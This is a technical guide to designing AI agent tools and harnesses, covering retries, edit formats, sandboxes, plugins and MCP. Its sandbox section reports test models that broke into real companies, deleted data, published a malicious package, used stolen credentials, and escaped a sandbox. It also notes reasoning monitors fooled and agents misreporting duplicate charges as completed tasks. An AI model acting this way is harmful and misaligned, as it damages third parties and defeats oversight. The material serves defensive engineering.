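Services can remove the uncertainty by accepting an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. The harness sends Rosa's charge with a key such as `charge-inv118-a7`. The service performs the charge once and stores the result under that key. If the harness sends the same request with the same key again, the service returns the stored result. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out the number of effects for each choice:

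| After the timeout | The request never ran | It is still running | It ran, but a lookup doesn't show it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 charge | 1 charge | 1 charge |
| Retry with a different key | 1 charge | 2 charges | 2 charges |
| Don't retry | 0 charges | 1 charge | 1 charge |

When all of Jiapeng Li's services accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. Among the late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1".

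The harness should therefore create and store the key itself. Liu and colleagues showed that a model can pick the wrong one. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. When the prompt labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases, compared with 39 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time.

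Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time window. Including the time window lets the user make an identical purchase later, but a retry that falls into the next window gets a new key and is no longer recognized as a duplicate. Storing one key per intended action avoids this. Keys also expire, after 24 hours in the rules Liu and colleagues used.

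For the many services that don't accept keys, the harness can look up the outcome and ask a person if it is still unclear. Li found a duplicate rate of 13% for actions the agent couldn't look up and 28% to 31% for those it could, because the strongest models usually asked the human operator when they had no lookup but trusted a result that could be out of date when they had one. The harness should also keep its own record of uncertain actions, because the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

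### What the model gets back

An error message should tell the model what to change. If Rosa has already paid, "Invalid request" may lead to the same command again. This result is more useful:

```json
{"error": "INV-118 is already paid. Open invoices for C-1042: INV-121. Ask the user before charging a different invoice."}
```

AutoGPT already did something similar when the model invented a command. Its message named the unknown command and referred the model to the list. Specific messages seem to work well. In a controlled test, agents corrected 95.0% of their bad commands after StateMirror told them exactly what was missing.

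After a timeout, the message to the model should describe the outcome as unknown, not as a failure. It also shouldn't promise more than the harness can do. In one of Jiapeng Li's wrappers, the message said that the wrapper would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help less often and relied on the check, which could not detect requests still in progress. Its rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

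Long results need a limit because they take up the context window. If the harness shortens a list without indicating that it did so, the model may treat the part it received as the whole list. To prevent this, the result can include a label such as "rows 1 to 20 of 74" and a marker the model can use to request the next page. Letting the model pass a filter to the tool is often better still, because the tool then returns only the relevant rows.

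A model doesn't have to copy a large table to show it to the user. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, compared two ways of delivering flight search results in a commercial travel agent. In the first, the model received all the rows and wrote out the table. In the second, the harness kept the rows and gave the model only the row count and the search terms. If the user asked for only afternoon flights, the model wrote a filter command, ordinary code applied it, and the matching rows went straight to the screen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first method produced a fully correct table in 45.7% of turns and the second in 92.3%.

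Table size caused most of the errors. When Hoang varied only the number of rows, the first method's accuracy fell from 83% with 5 rows to 6% with 100, while the second made no errors. The model left out flights more often than it invented them, which it rarely did. For example, it showed 55 of 74 rows and then applied the user's next request to only those 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled larger tables but was right only half the time with 198 rows.

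Hoang works for the company that runs the travel agent. Newer models can probably copy longer tables, but they would still have to generate every row, which made the first method about six times slower on average. The second method failed in 26 of 339 turns, and in 22 of those the model wrote a valid filter command with the wrong arguments.

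## Building in search, browsing, file handling and code execution

Most of an agent's commands go to a small set of built-in tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a source-code study of 13 open-source coding agents, found between 0 and 37 tools per agent, but every agent whose model chose its own steps could read, search and edit files and run commands. Only one of the 13 had a built-in web browser. AutoGPT's command list already covered all these functions in 2023. Since then, builders have mostly changed what such tools return and which requests the tools reject.

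### Search results and whole pages

An agent usually gets web access through two tools. A search tool takes a query and returns a list of results, often with a title, an address and a short snippet of text for each. A fetch tool takes one address and returns the page. Ten snippets of 200 characters come to about 600 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation 25,000, and a research paper in PDF 125,000. Snippets save tokens but can leave out important details. For example, a snippet might include a shop's 30-day return policy but not the next sentence on the page, which excludes sale items. A model that answers from the snippet would then miss the exception.

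AutoGPT's `browse_website` command took a page's address and a `question` argument specifying what to look for on the page. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, stevenic sketched a replacement agent with a site search that returned only the most relevant chunk of text. Such tools keep the model's input short by filtering out text, which the model then never receives.

The fetch guide and Anthropic's *Web search tool* describe a typical pair of tools in 2026:

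| | Search | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes | a query | an address |
| The developer can set | a maximum number of searches, allowed or blocked sites, the user's rough location | a maximum number of fetches, allowed or blocked sites, a maximum length |
| The tool returns | the address, title, age and content of each result | the full text of a page or PDF |
| Price on top of tokens | $10 per 1,000 searches | none |
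| Typical failures | the query is too long, nothing matches, the limit is used up | the page is unreachable, JavaScript builds it in the browser, the text exceeds the limit and the tool cuts it off |

Some failures are easy to miss. A failed search returns a successful web response with an error code inside, and a search that matches nothing returns an empty list without an error. Failed searches also count towards the search limit. Anthropic estimates one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison, so a limit of five could stop a comparison halfway. Fetched pages may be outdated stored copies.

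The fetch tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or search results. An address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so this rule makes it harder for a hostile page to extract such data. It also prevents the model from reaching the next page of a list by guessing its address.

Anthropic runs both tools on its own servers. The model writes a query, and the servers run the search and add the results to the model's input. This may happen several times before the harness receives anything. The developer doesn't need an account with a search engine. But the harness can't check a query before it goes out or ask the user to approve it, so the developer has to set all limits in advance. If the harness runs the tool instead, it can reach a company's internal pages and remove menus and advertisements from a page before the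 model gets the text.

Mixing the two kinds of tools complicates the agent loop. If the model requests a web search and one of the harness's own tools together, Anthropic returns the harness's command first and runs the search after the harness has sent its result. During a long series of searches, the service may pause, and the harness must then send the unfinished message back unchanged. Search results contain encrypted text, and a request fails if any of that text is missing or altered. A harness that shortens old tool results to save space must therefore leave search results intact.

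### A page as text, as a tree or as a picture

Extracted text is enough for reading an article, but to press a button the model also needs a way to refer to it. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same early Wikipedia page in several forms. Here is its link to the home page in each of them, with extracted text added for comparison:

| Form | The link | How the model clicks it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | `HomePage` | it can't |
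| HTML, the page's source code | `<a bid="7" href="/" visible="">HomePage</a>` | by number, as in `click('7')` |
| Accessibility tree | `[7] link 'HomePage', clickable, visible` | by number |
| Screenshot | a picture of the word | by its position on the screen |

Browsers build an accessibility tree for screen readers, which describes the page by listing its headings, links, buttons and form fields with their labels. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. However, the tree's quality depends on the site's markup, and many sites don't fully meet accessibility standards, so a button may appear without a name.

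Screenshots preserve the layout, but models often have trouble locating elements precisely in them, as *A11y-Compressor* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. An agent that relies on screenshots may also have to scroll to find a button further down the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent reading HTML or the tree can consider that button without scrolling, if the text includes elements outside the visible area.

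Builders long assumed that shorter descriptions of a page were better. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, tested this on 330 office tasks in ServiceNow, a workplace platform. The agent could take up to 15 steps per task. These are the success rates for eight of the set-ups:

| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
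| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | no image input |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | no image input |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
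| *Input tokens per step (GPT-5.1)* | *6,720* | *56,653* | *7,446* |

The stronger models did better with HTML, and most of the weaker ones did worse. The researchers counted the actions the browser rejected. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b referred to nonexistent elements far more often, while GPT-5.1 did so barely more often. Fewer clicks landed on an overlapping element, particularly for the stronger models. The HTML in this test included styling information about which elements lie on top of others, so plainer HTML might help less.

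HTML took more than eight times as many tokens as the tree, or about 850,000 against 100,000 over 15 steps. It helped models filter and sort lists and read charts, but mostly hurt when they filled in forms or ordered from a catalogue. Filtering alone accounted for 11.8 points of Claude's 14.6-point gain. All the tasks ran on one platform, so the result justifies testing HTML on a site where a capable model fails with the tree, but not using it everywhere.

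Adding a screenshot to the tree increased token use by about 11% and raised GPT-5.1's score by 3.9 to 6.7 points. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) found no significant difference on a calendar task, where Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 13 of 104 runs with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with the tree and a screenshot. With so few successes, that test could have missed a modest gain. Neither study reports results for screenshots alone.

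The model also needs some record of earlier pages. When Enomoto and colleagues gave the model the previous nine pages in full, each step used 39,011 tokens. Giving it only the changes from one page to the next used 13,670. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort scored 58.8% either way, three points higher than with no history.

Extracting a page's accessibility tree takes time, and builders have to cut very large trees to fit a token limit, according to the survey of earlier work in *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026). If the harness cuts off the end, it may remove the button that submits a long form. The harness can avoid this by returning only the part of the page near the current position, with a note about what comes before and after.

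### Reading files, and what SWE-agent tested

File tools have the same problem of length. A good reading tool takes a file name and a range of lines, and returns the lines with their numbers and a note of what it left out:

```text
[billing.py, 200 lines in total]
(193 lines above)
194: def charge(customer, amount):
195:     timeout = 30
196:     return send("charge", customer, amount, timeout)
197:
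198: def refund(customer, amount):
199:     timeout = 30
200:     return send("refund", customer, amount, timeout)
```

This layout comes from SWE-agent, which researchers at Princeton built to find out how much the design of an agent's tools matters. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, three search commands, and an edit command that replaced a range of lines. The edit command ran a syntax check, discarded any edit that introduced a serious error, and showed the model what had gone wrong. A search with more than 50 matches returned none of them and asked for a narrower query. The researchers then changed one part at a time and measured how many of 300 real software bugs the agent fixed:

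| Set-up | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Edits without a syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| All earlier results kept in full, not just the last five | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

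Showing matches one at a time, as a text editor does for people, was worse than having no search commands at all. The model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window. One percentage point is only three bugs here, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The often-quoted gain of 10.7 points over a plain shell compares the complete interface with a shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt. A shell agent with an example fixed 11.0%, which reduces the gap to 7.0 points.

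Editing was the hardest part for GPT-4 Turbo. In a run on 2,294 bugs, 51.7% of attempts included at least one failed edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure.

These numbers describe a model from 2023. The success of mini-SWE-agent, which uses only the shell, shows that newer models can do without special commands, but they can still benefit from shorter input. In *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 used a smaller model to retrieve the relevant part of a file instead of reading the file itself. The smaller model returned on average 39.7% of the requested content, and total cost fell by 7.7%, with slightly more bugs fixed.

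### One edit in three formats

Suppose the user wants to give refunds 60 seconds instead of 30, which means changing line 199 of `billing.py`. The model can write the edit in three ways. The simplest is to write the whole file again, with one character different:

```json
{"file": "billing.py", "text": "... all 200 lines, with 60 in line 199 ..."}
```

With exact string replacement, the model copies the old text and gives the new text:

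```json
{"file": "billing.py", "old": "def refund(customer, amount):\n    timeout = 30", "new": "def refund(customer, amount):\n    timeout = 60"}
```

A patch marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The unmarked lines are context, and the numbers give the position of the change, here five lines starting at line 196:

```diff
--- billing.py
+++ billing.py
@@ -196,5 +196,5 @@
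     return send("charge", customer, amount, timeout)
 
 def refund(customer, amount):
-    timeout = 30
+    timeout = 60
     return send("refund", customer, amount, timeout)
```

| Format | Tokens the model writes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 2,000 | The model drops or changes other lines |
| Exact replacement | 40 | The old text is missing or occurs more than once |
| Patch | 65 | The line numbers or context lines are wrong |

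The counts assume 3.5 characters per token and an average of 35 characters per line.

The replacement includes the line `def refund(customer, amount):` for a reason. If the model had given only `timeout = 30` as the old text, the tool would have found it in lines 195 and 199. A tool that changed the first match would have altered the time limit for charges, and one that changed both would have altered charges as well as refunds. A safe tool changes nothing and returns a message the model can act on:

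```json
{"error": "'timeout = 30' occurs twice, in lines 195 and 199. Add surrounding lines so that the old text is unique."}
```

The old text may also be missing from the file, for example because the model wrote `timeout=30` without spaces or because someone has changed the line since the model read it. The model should then read the file again, because its copy may be out of date. The editing agent in *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) has instructions to do this whenever the old text is missing or ambiguous.

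In the *ChainSWE* (2026) format, the new text replaces the entire file if the search text is empty. A model that omits the search text by mistake would replace all 200 lines of `billing.py` with a fragment. Rewriting a file should be a separate command, so that the harness can ask for confirmation before running it.

### Which edit format to use

Line numbers are the weak point of patches. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model separately on each format and compared the share of tasks it solved across five test sets:

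| Format the model learned | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Patch with line numbers | 33.2% |
| The same, with numbered lines in the input | 37.7% |
| Patch located by its text, with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Patch that rewrites whole functions | 57.3% |

A patch located by its text works like string replacement, since the software searches for the context lines instead of counting lines. Rewriting whole functions did as well as rewriting whole files, perhaps because a complete function resembles the code in the model's training data more than scattered lines do. A version that learned to choose the shorter of these two formats scored 58.0% and, on long files, reduced cost and response time by more than 30%.

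Larger models can also struggle with patches if they haven't trained on the format. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, security researcher Can Bölük (_can1357, 2026) tested 16 models on small bugs inserted into JavaScript files. OpenAI's patch format was the worst choice for nearly all of them, and Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time. In the format that worked best for most models, the reading tool gives each line a short tag computed from its content, such as `199:f1`, and the model refers to a line by its tag instead of copying the text. If the line has changed since the model read it, the tag no longer matches and the tool rejects the edit. Grok Code Fast 1, a small model, went from a score of 6.7% to 68.3%.

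A smaller retest did not confirm the advantage of tags over replacement. In nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace*, three models scored 5 to 25 percentage points lower with tags in Python, and the results in TypeScript and Rust were mixed. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so a 5-point difference is a single task.

The retest's list of 20 failed replacements may be more useful. In about 11, the model had invented the text it was trying to replace. In about 8, it had copied the line numbers that the reading tool added, as in `199:     timeout = 30`. The replacement tool could remove these numbers or mention them in its error message. Only one failure involved stray spaces, and nwyin's software never had to use its tolerance for small differences in spacing. Such tolerance is also risky in Python, where indentation determines which block a line belongs to.

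Failed edits have become less common, but they still happen. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 93.4% of GPT-5's replacements had no formatting errors, compared with 75.6% to 82.0% for Kimi K2, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7. The researchers then had the main model describe each change in ordinary language and a smaller model carry it out, in a setup that also used the file-reading helper. This raised the other three models' rates to between 93.9% and 95.9%, but it raised the share of bugs they fixed by only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, so most failed edits had evidently led to a retry rather than a failed task. For GPT-5, the two helpers together cut costs by 17.9% and raised the share of bugs fixed from 69.9% to 72.0%.

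A builder should start with the edit format that the model's provider uses in its own coding agent. OpenAI's Codex uses a patch, and Claude Code uses exact replacement. An agent that supports many models needs more than one format. *Inside the Scaffold* found that Aider has 13 edit formats and chooses one to suit the model, while OpenCode chooses between replacement and a patch. Rewriting the whole file still makes sense for short files. _can1357 cites a finding by Cursor, the maker of a code editor, that it works better than patch-like formats for files under 400 lines.

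### Running code and returning its output

Code execution tools take a program or shell command, and often a time limit. AutoGPT's `execute_python_file` took only a file name, so the model had to write the program to disk first. Its `evaluate_code` took the code directly. In the forum session, the model used that command to pick the best of eight story ideas. Stevenic objected that asking a model to run a program means asking it to guess. As printed in the thread, the program would have produced a syntax error in a real Python interpreter, because the phrase "A young couple's relationship" has an apostrophe inside a single-quoted string.

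The builder has to decide what survives from one command to the next. If every command starts a fresh process, as in mini-SWE-agent, only changes to files persist. Suppose the model runs these two commands separately:

```bash
cd reports
ls
```

When each command runs in a fresh process, running `cd reports` and then `ls` lists the original folder, because the change of folder ended with the first command. The model has to write `cd reports && ls` instead. The advantage is that every command starts from a known state, and a crash affects nothing else.

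A persistent session keeps the current folder, variables and loaded data. This suits data analysis, where the model might spend a minute loading a large table and then run ten queries on it. But old state can hide errors. If the model renames a variable in its code, the old one still exists in the session, so a leftover reference to it works now but fails when someone runs the finished program from the start. A stuck command can also block every later one, so the tool needs a way to restart the session. It should report each restart, because the model may otherwise rely on variables that no longer exist.

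An agent can run code in a shell or a notebook. A shell returns the printed text and an exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded. The harness should pass the exit code on to the model, since a program may fail without printing anything. A shell suits software tests, version control and other programs that run from the command line. A notebook runs Python in pieces in a persistent session and can return charts as well as text.

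Output needs a limit, as other long results do. A 2-megabyte log comes to about 570,000 tokens, more than half of even a one-million-token context window. It is better to return the beginning and end of the output, state how many lines are missing, and save the full text to a file that the model can search. Returning only the first few thousand characters works poorly for software tests, which usually print their summary of failures at the end. Empty output also needs a message. When a command printed nothing, SWE-agent reported that it had run successfully without output, so that the model wouldn't treat the lack of output as an error.

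### What a sandbox blocks and what it leaves open

A command can pass every check and approval and still do harm that nobody foresaw. A sandbox limits the damage by restricting which files, networks and credentials a running program can reach. Builders use four main mechanisms, often together:

| Mechanism | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses a program access to certain files or to the network | Everything the rules allow, and flaws in the kernel |
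| Container | The program gets its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel | Folders and keys that the builder passes in, and flaws in the kernel |
| Virtual machine | The program runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel | Shared folders, network connections, and flaws in the software that simulates the computer |
| Network allow-list | A firewall or intermediary server passes on connections only to listed addresses | Anything that a listed site accepts, including uploads |

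A virtual machine is the strongest barrier of the first three, because an attacker who takes over its kernel still has to break out of the simulated machine. It takes more memory and usually starts more slowly. None of the three protects what the builder deliberately shares. If a container can write to the user's project folder, an agent inside it can delete the project. If an allow-list includes a code-hosting site, the agent can download software from that site, and an agent that also has the user's password can publish private code there. Keys are safer in a separate program that runs outside the sandbox and adds them to approved requests.

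In April 2026, *Inside the Scaffold* found no common standard for running commands safely among the 13 agents it examined. Codex restricted commands with operating-system rules on both Linux and macOS. Five others, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, used containers. Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode ran commands in an ordinary shell on the user's machine and relied on other safeguards, such as Gemini CLI's approval rules. Cline saved a checkpoint of the project after every command, which let the user restore the files but not undo a sent email or a deletion on another computer.

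### Test environments with the internet left on

Two series of incidents that came to light between July and September 2026 show different ways a sandbox can fail. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. There, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so its models could reach the internet without breaking out.

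Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers a search of 141,006 test runs. The exercises asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the setting was a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew otherwise. A later search turned up a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. The outcomes were as follows:

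| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public repository of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
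| An internal research model | Broke into a real company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

When Anthropic published its first report, the two companies it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had described the real systems as part of the exercise. By September it had changed its view. It reran the Mythos 5 session from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted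 signs that they were on the real internet. Builders therefore can't rely on a model to notice that a sandbox is open. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Monitors that read the model's reasoning would not have been enough either. When Anthropic tested such monitors on the records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents from the July report.

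In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to give sandboxes no internet access by default, allow connections only to the model's API, and keep the API keys outside the sandbox. It also asks them to verify these settings before every test and to have the model itself look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision. Partners should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when they can't reach the intended target.

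An ordinary developer can copy the most important of these checks with a few lines of code. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address that should be blocked, and the harness cancels the run if the connection succeeds. Anthropic also advises writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The claim in the original prompts became false when someone misconfigured the network, but an instruction would still have applied.

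## Connecting outside tools through plugins

Plugins connect an agent to outside services that its search, file and shell tools can't use on their own, such as a company's billing service or a user's calendar. A plugin can add tools for the model to call, instructions for it to read, or code that runs on certain events, such as when the agent is about to run a command. A billing plugin might include a `create_charge` tool, a written procedure for refunds, and a script that blocks any charge above 500 dollars. Designs since 2023 differ mainly in where the plugin's code runs, which affects what the code can access and who can change it.

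### Plugins inside AutoGPT's own process

An AutoGPT plugin was a Python class with a pair of methods for each event. As Cugunov (2024), in *Unlocking the Power of Auto-GPT and Its Plugins*, explains, the first method returned true or false to declare whether the plugin handled the event, and the second did the work. The limit on charges would look like this:

```python
def can_handle_pre_command(self):
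    return True

def pre_command(self, command_name, arguments):
    if command_name == "create_charge" and arguments["amount_cents"] > 50000:
        return "do_nothing", {}
    return command_name, arguments
```

Before running a command, AutoGPT called the first of a pair of methods in every plugin. If that method returned `True`, AutoGPT passed the command to the second method and ran the command it returned, which in this example was `do_nothing`. Another pair, which included `post_prompt`, let a plugin add its own commands to the numbered list in the prompt.

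Cugunov wrote a plugin that forwarded AutoGPT's messages to the Telegram chat app and could wait for the user's answer, so that the user could control an agent running at home from a phone. The official plugin template covered many events that such a plugin didn't need, and it was already out of date. Cugunov therefore suggests copying an existing plugin and making the unused methods return `False`.

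The plugin's code ran in the same process as the agent. It could read the agent's keys and message history and change commands meant for other plugins. Calls to plugin methods were scattered throughout AutoGPT's code, so a change to the agent could break plugins.

### ChatGPT plugins and their successors

OpenAI announced a different design, ChatGPT plugins, on 23 March 2023, a week before AutoGPT's release. Each plugin was a web service that ran on its provider's own servers and published two files. The first, the manifest, named and described the plugin. The second described the service in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing a web service's addresses, arguments and responses.

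Willison (2023), in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, shows both files for a plugin that ran database queries. This is the manifest, shortened:

```json
{
  "name_for_human": "Query datasette.io",
  "name_for_model": "datasette_datasette_io_3c330f",
  "description_for_model": "Run SQLite queries against a database ...",
  "auth": {"type": "none"},
  "api": {"type": "openapi", "url": "..."}
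}
```

The OpenAPI file listed a single operation, `query`, with a required argument for the query text. ChatGPT placed the documentation of every enabled plugin in the model's input. When Willison asked for the most popular plugins in the database, the model wrote a query that sorted them by star count and kept the top five. ChatGPT sent the query to the service, and the model turned the five rows into a readable list. In other sessions, the model looked up an answer and then made up a different one. Willison suspected that ChatGPT was shortening long results without marking the cut in the model's input.

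In *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, Rickard points out that nothing in such a plugin depended on the model, so it should keep working when OpenAI changed models. But it relied on people using it in ChatGPT, and few did. In June 2023, Willison (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Plugins Don’t Have PMF* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins had not yet found product-market fit. Willison used OpenAI's own browsing and code tools daily but no third-party plugin regularly. Rickard thought few people used plugins because those who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and those who don't know find it hard to steer a model towards it by chatting.

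In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone can make without programming, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had taken plugins off ChatGPT's home screen. Users could no longer start conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI cited the popularity of GPTs, which numbered in the hundreds of thousands, while the plugin store had just over 1,000 entries. The comparison favours GPTs because a plugin needed a working web service. But OpenAI also said that GPTs could do everything plugins could, according to a quotation in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*.

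In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to models. In 2025 it adopted one published by Anthropic, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to a timeline in DragApp's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. Zapier, which links online services, moved from a ChatGPT plugin to a product called AI Actions, and then to an MCP server that offers more than 40,000 actions in over 9,000 apps. OpenAI has since started using the word "plugin" again, with a new meaning. OpenAI's *Plugins* describes a plugin as a package of instructions and MCP servers, with an optional user interface. ChatGPT and Codex share a directory of these plugins.

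### How MCP divides the work

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application that runs the agent, and it includes the harness. A server is a program that offers tools and can also offer data and ready-made prompts. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server, so a host connected to a billing server and a calendar server runs two clients.

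The host keeps the full conversation. The billing server receives the arguments of any command sent to it, but it cannot use the protocol to read the user's other messages or the calendar server's results.

A server can run on the user's machine or elsewhere. The client starts a local server as a separate process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. For a remote server, the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. The server replies with one JSON object or with a stream that can carry progress reports before the final result. A local server typically serves one client, while a remote server typically serves many. Both use the same messages, which follow JSON-RPC, a simple standard in which each request has an ID, a method name and parameters.

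### One charge, message by message

Suppose the billing service runs a remote MCP server. The client first asks for its tools:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list", "params": {}}
```

The server returns a tool definition much like those in the first section:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "create_charge",
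      "description": "Charge a customer for an open invoice.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "customer": {"type": "string"},
          "invoice": {"type": "string"},
          "amount_cents": {"type": "integer"}
        },
        "required": ["customer", "invoice", "amount_cents"]
      },
      "outputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"charge_id": {"type": "string"}},
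        "required": ["charge_id"]
      },
      "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false, "idempotentHint": false}
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The optional output schema describes the result, which matters most to a model that calls tools from programs, as Rai found.

The host converts the definition to the format its model was trained on and adds it to the input. The user writes "Charge Rosa for invoice 118", and the model issues a `create_charge` command. MCP has no influence on how the model writes this command. After the harness has checked it, the client sends it on:

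```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_charge

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "create_charge",
   "arguments": {"customer": "C-1042", "invoice": "INV-118", "amount_cents": 4000},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
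     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "billing-agent", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {"form": {}}}
   }}}
```

The `_meta` field describes the client. (The first request needs one too, left out above for brevity.) Its last line declares that the client can put questions to the user, which MCP calls elicitation. This server wants a confirmation before it moves money, so it returns a question in place of a result:

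```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "confirm": {
       "method": "elicitation/create",
       "params": {
         "mode": "form",
         "message": "Charge Rosa $40.00 for invoice 118?",
         "requestedSchema": {
           "type": "object",
           "properties": {"ok": {"type": "boolean"}},
           "required": ["ok"]
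         }}}},
   "requestState": "s-81f0"}}
```

The host shows the question to the user, who agrees. The client then repeats the call under a new ID, with the answer and the server's `requestState` string attached (`_meta` left out again):

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "create_charge",
   "arguments": {"customer": "C-1042", "invoice": "INV-118", "amount_cents": 4000},
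   "inputResponses": {"confirm": {"action": "accept", "content": {"ok": true}}},
   "requestState": "s-81f0"}}
```

Now the server makes the charge and returns the result twice, as text and as structured data:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "{\"charge_id\": \"ch_5521\"}"}],
   "structuredContent": {"charge_id": "ch_5521"},
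   "isError": false}}
```

The client should check the structured data against the output schema. The host then adds the result to the model's input, and the agent loop continues.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates two kinds of error. If a tool call fails because, for example, a payment has already been made, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation. The host should pass this result to the model so that it can correct itself. If the client asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error. The host may pass this to the model too, but the model is less likely to fix it.

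### Hints about what a tool does

The `annotations` field holds hints about a tool's behaviour, which a host can use to decide when to ask the user for approval:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
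| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties, such as websites | true |

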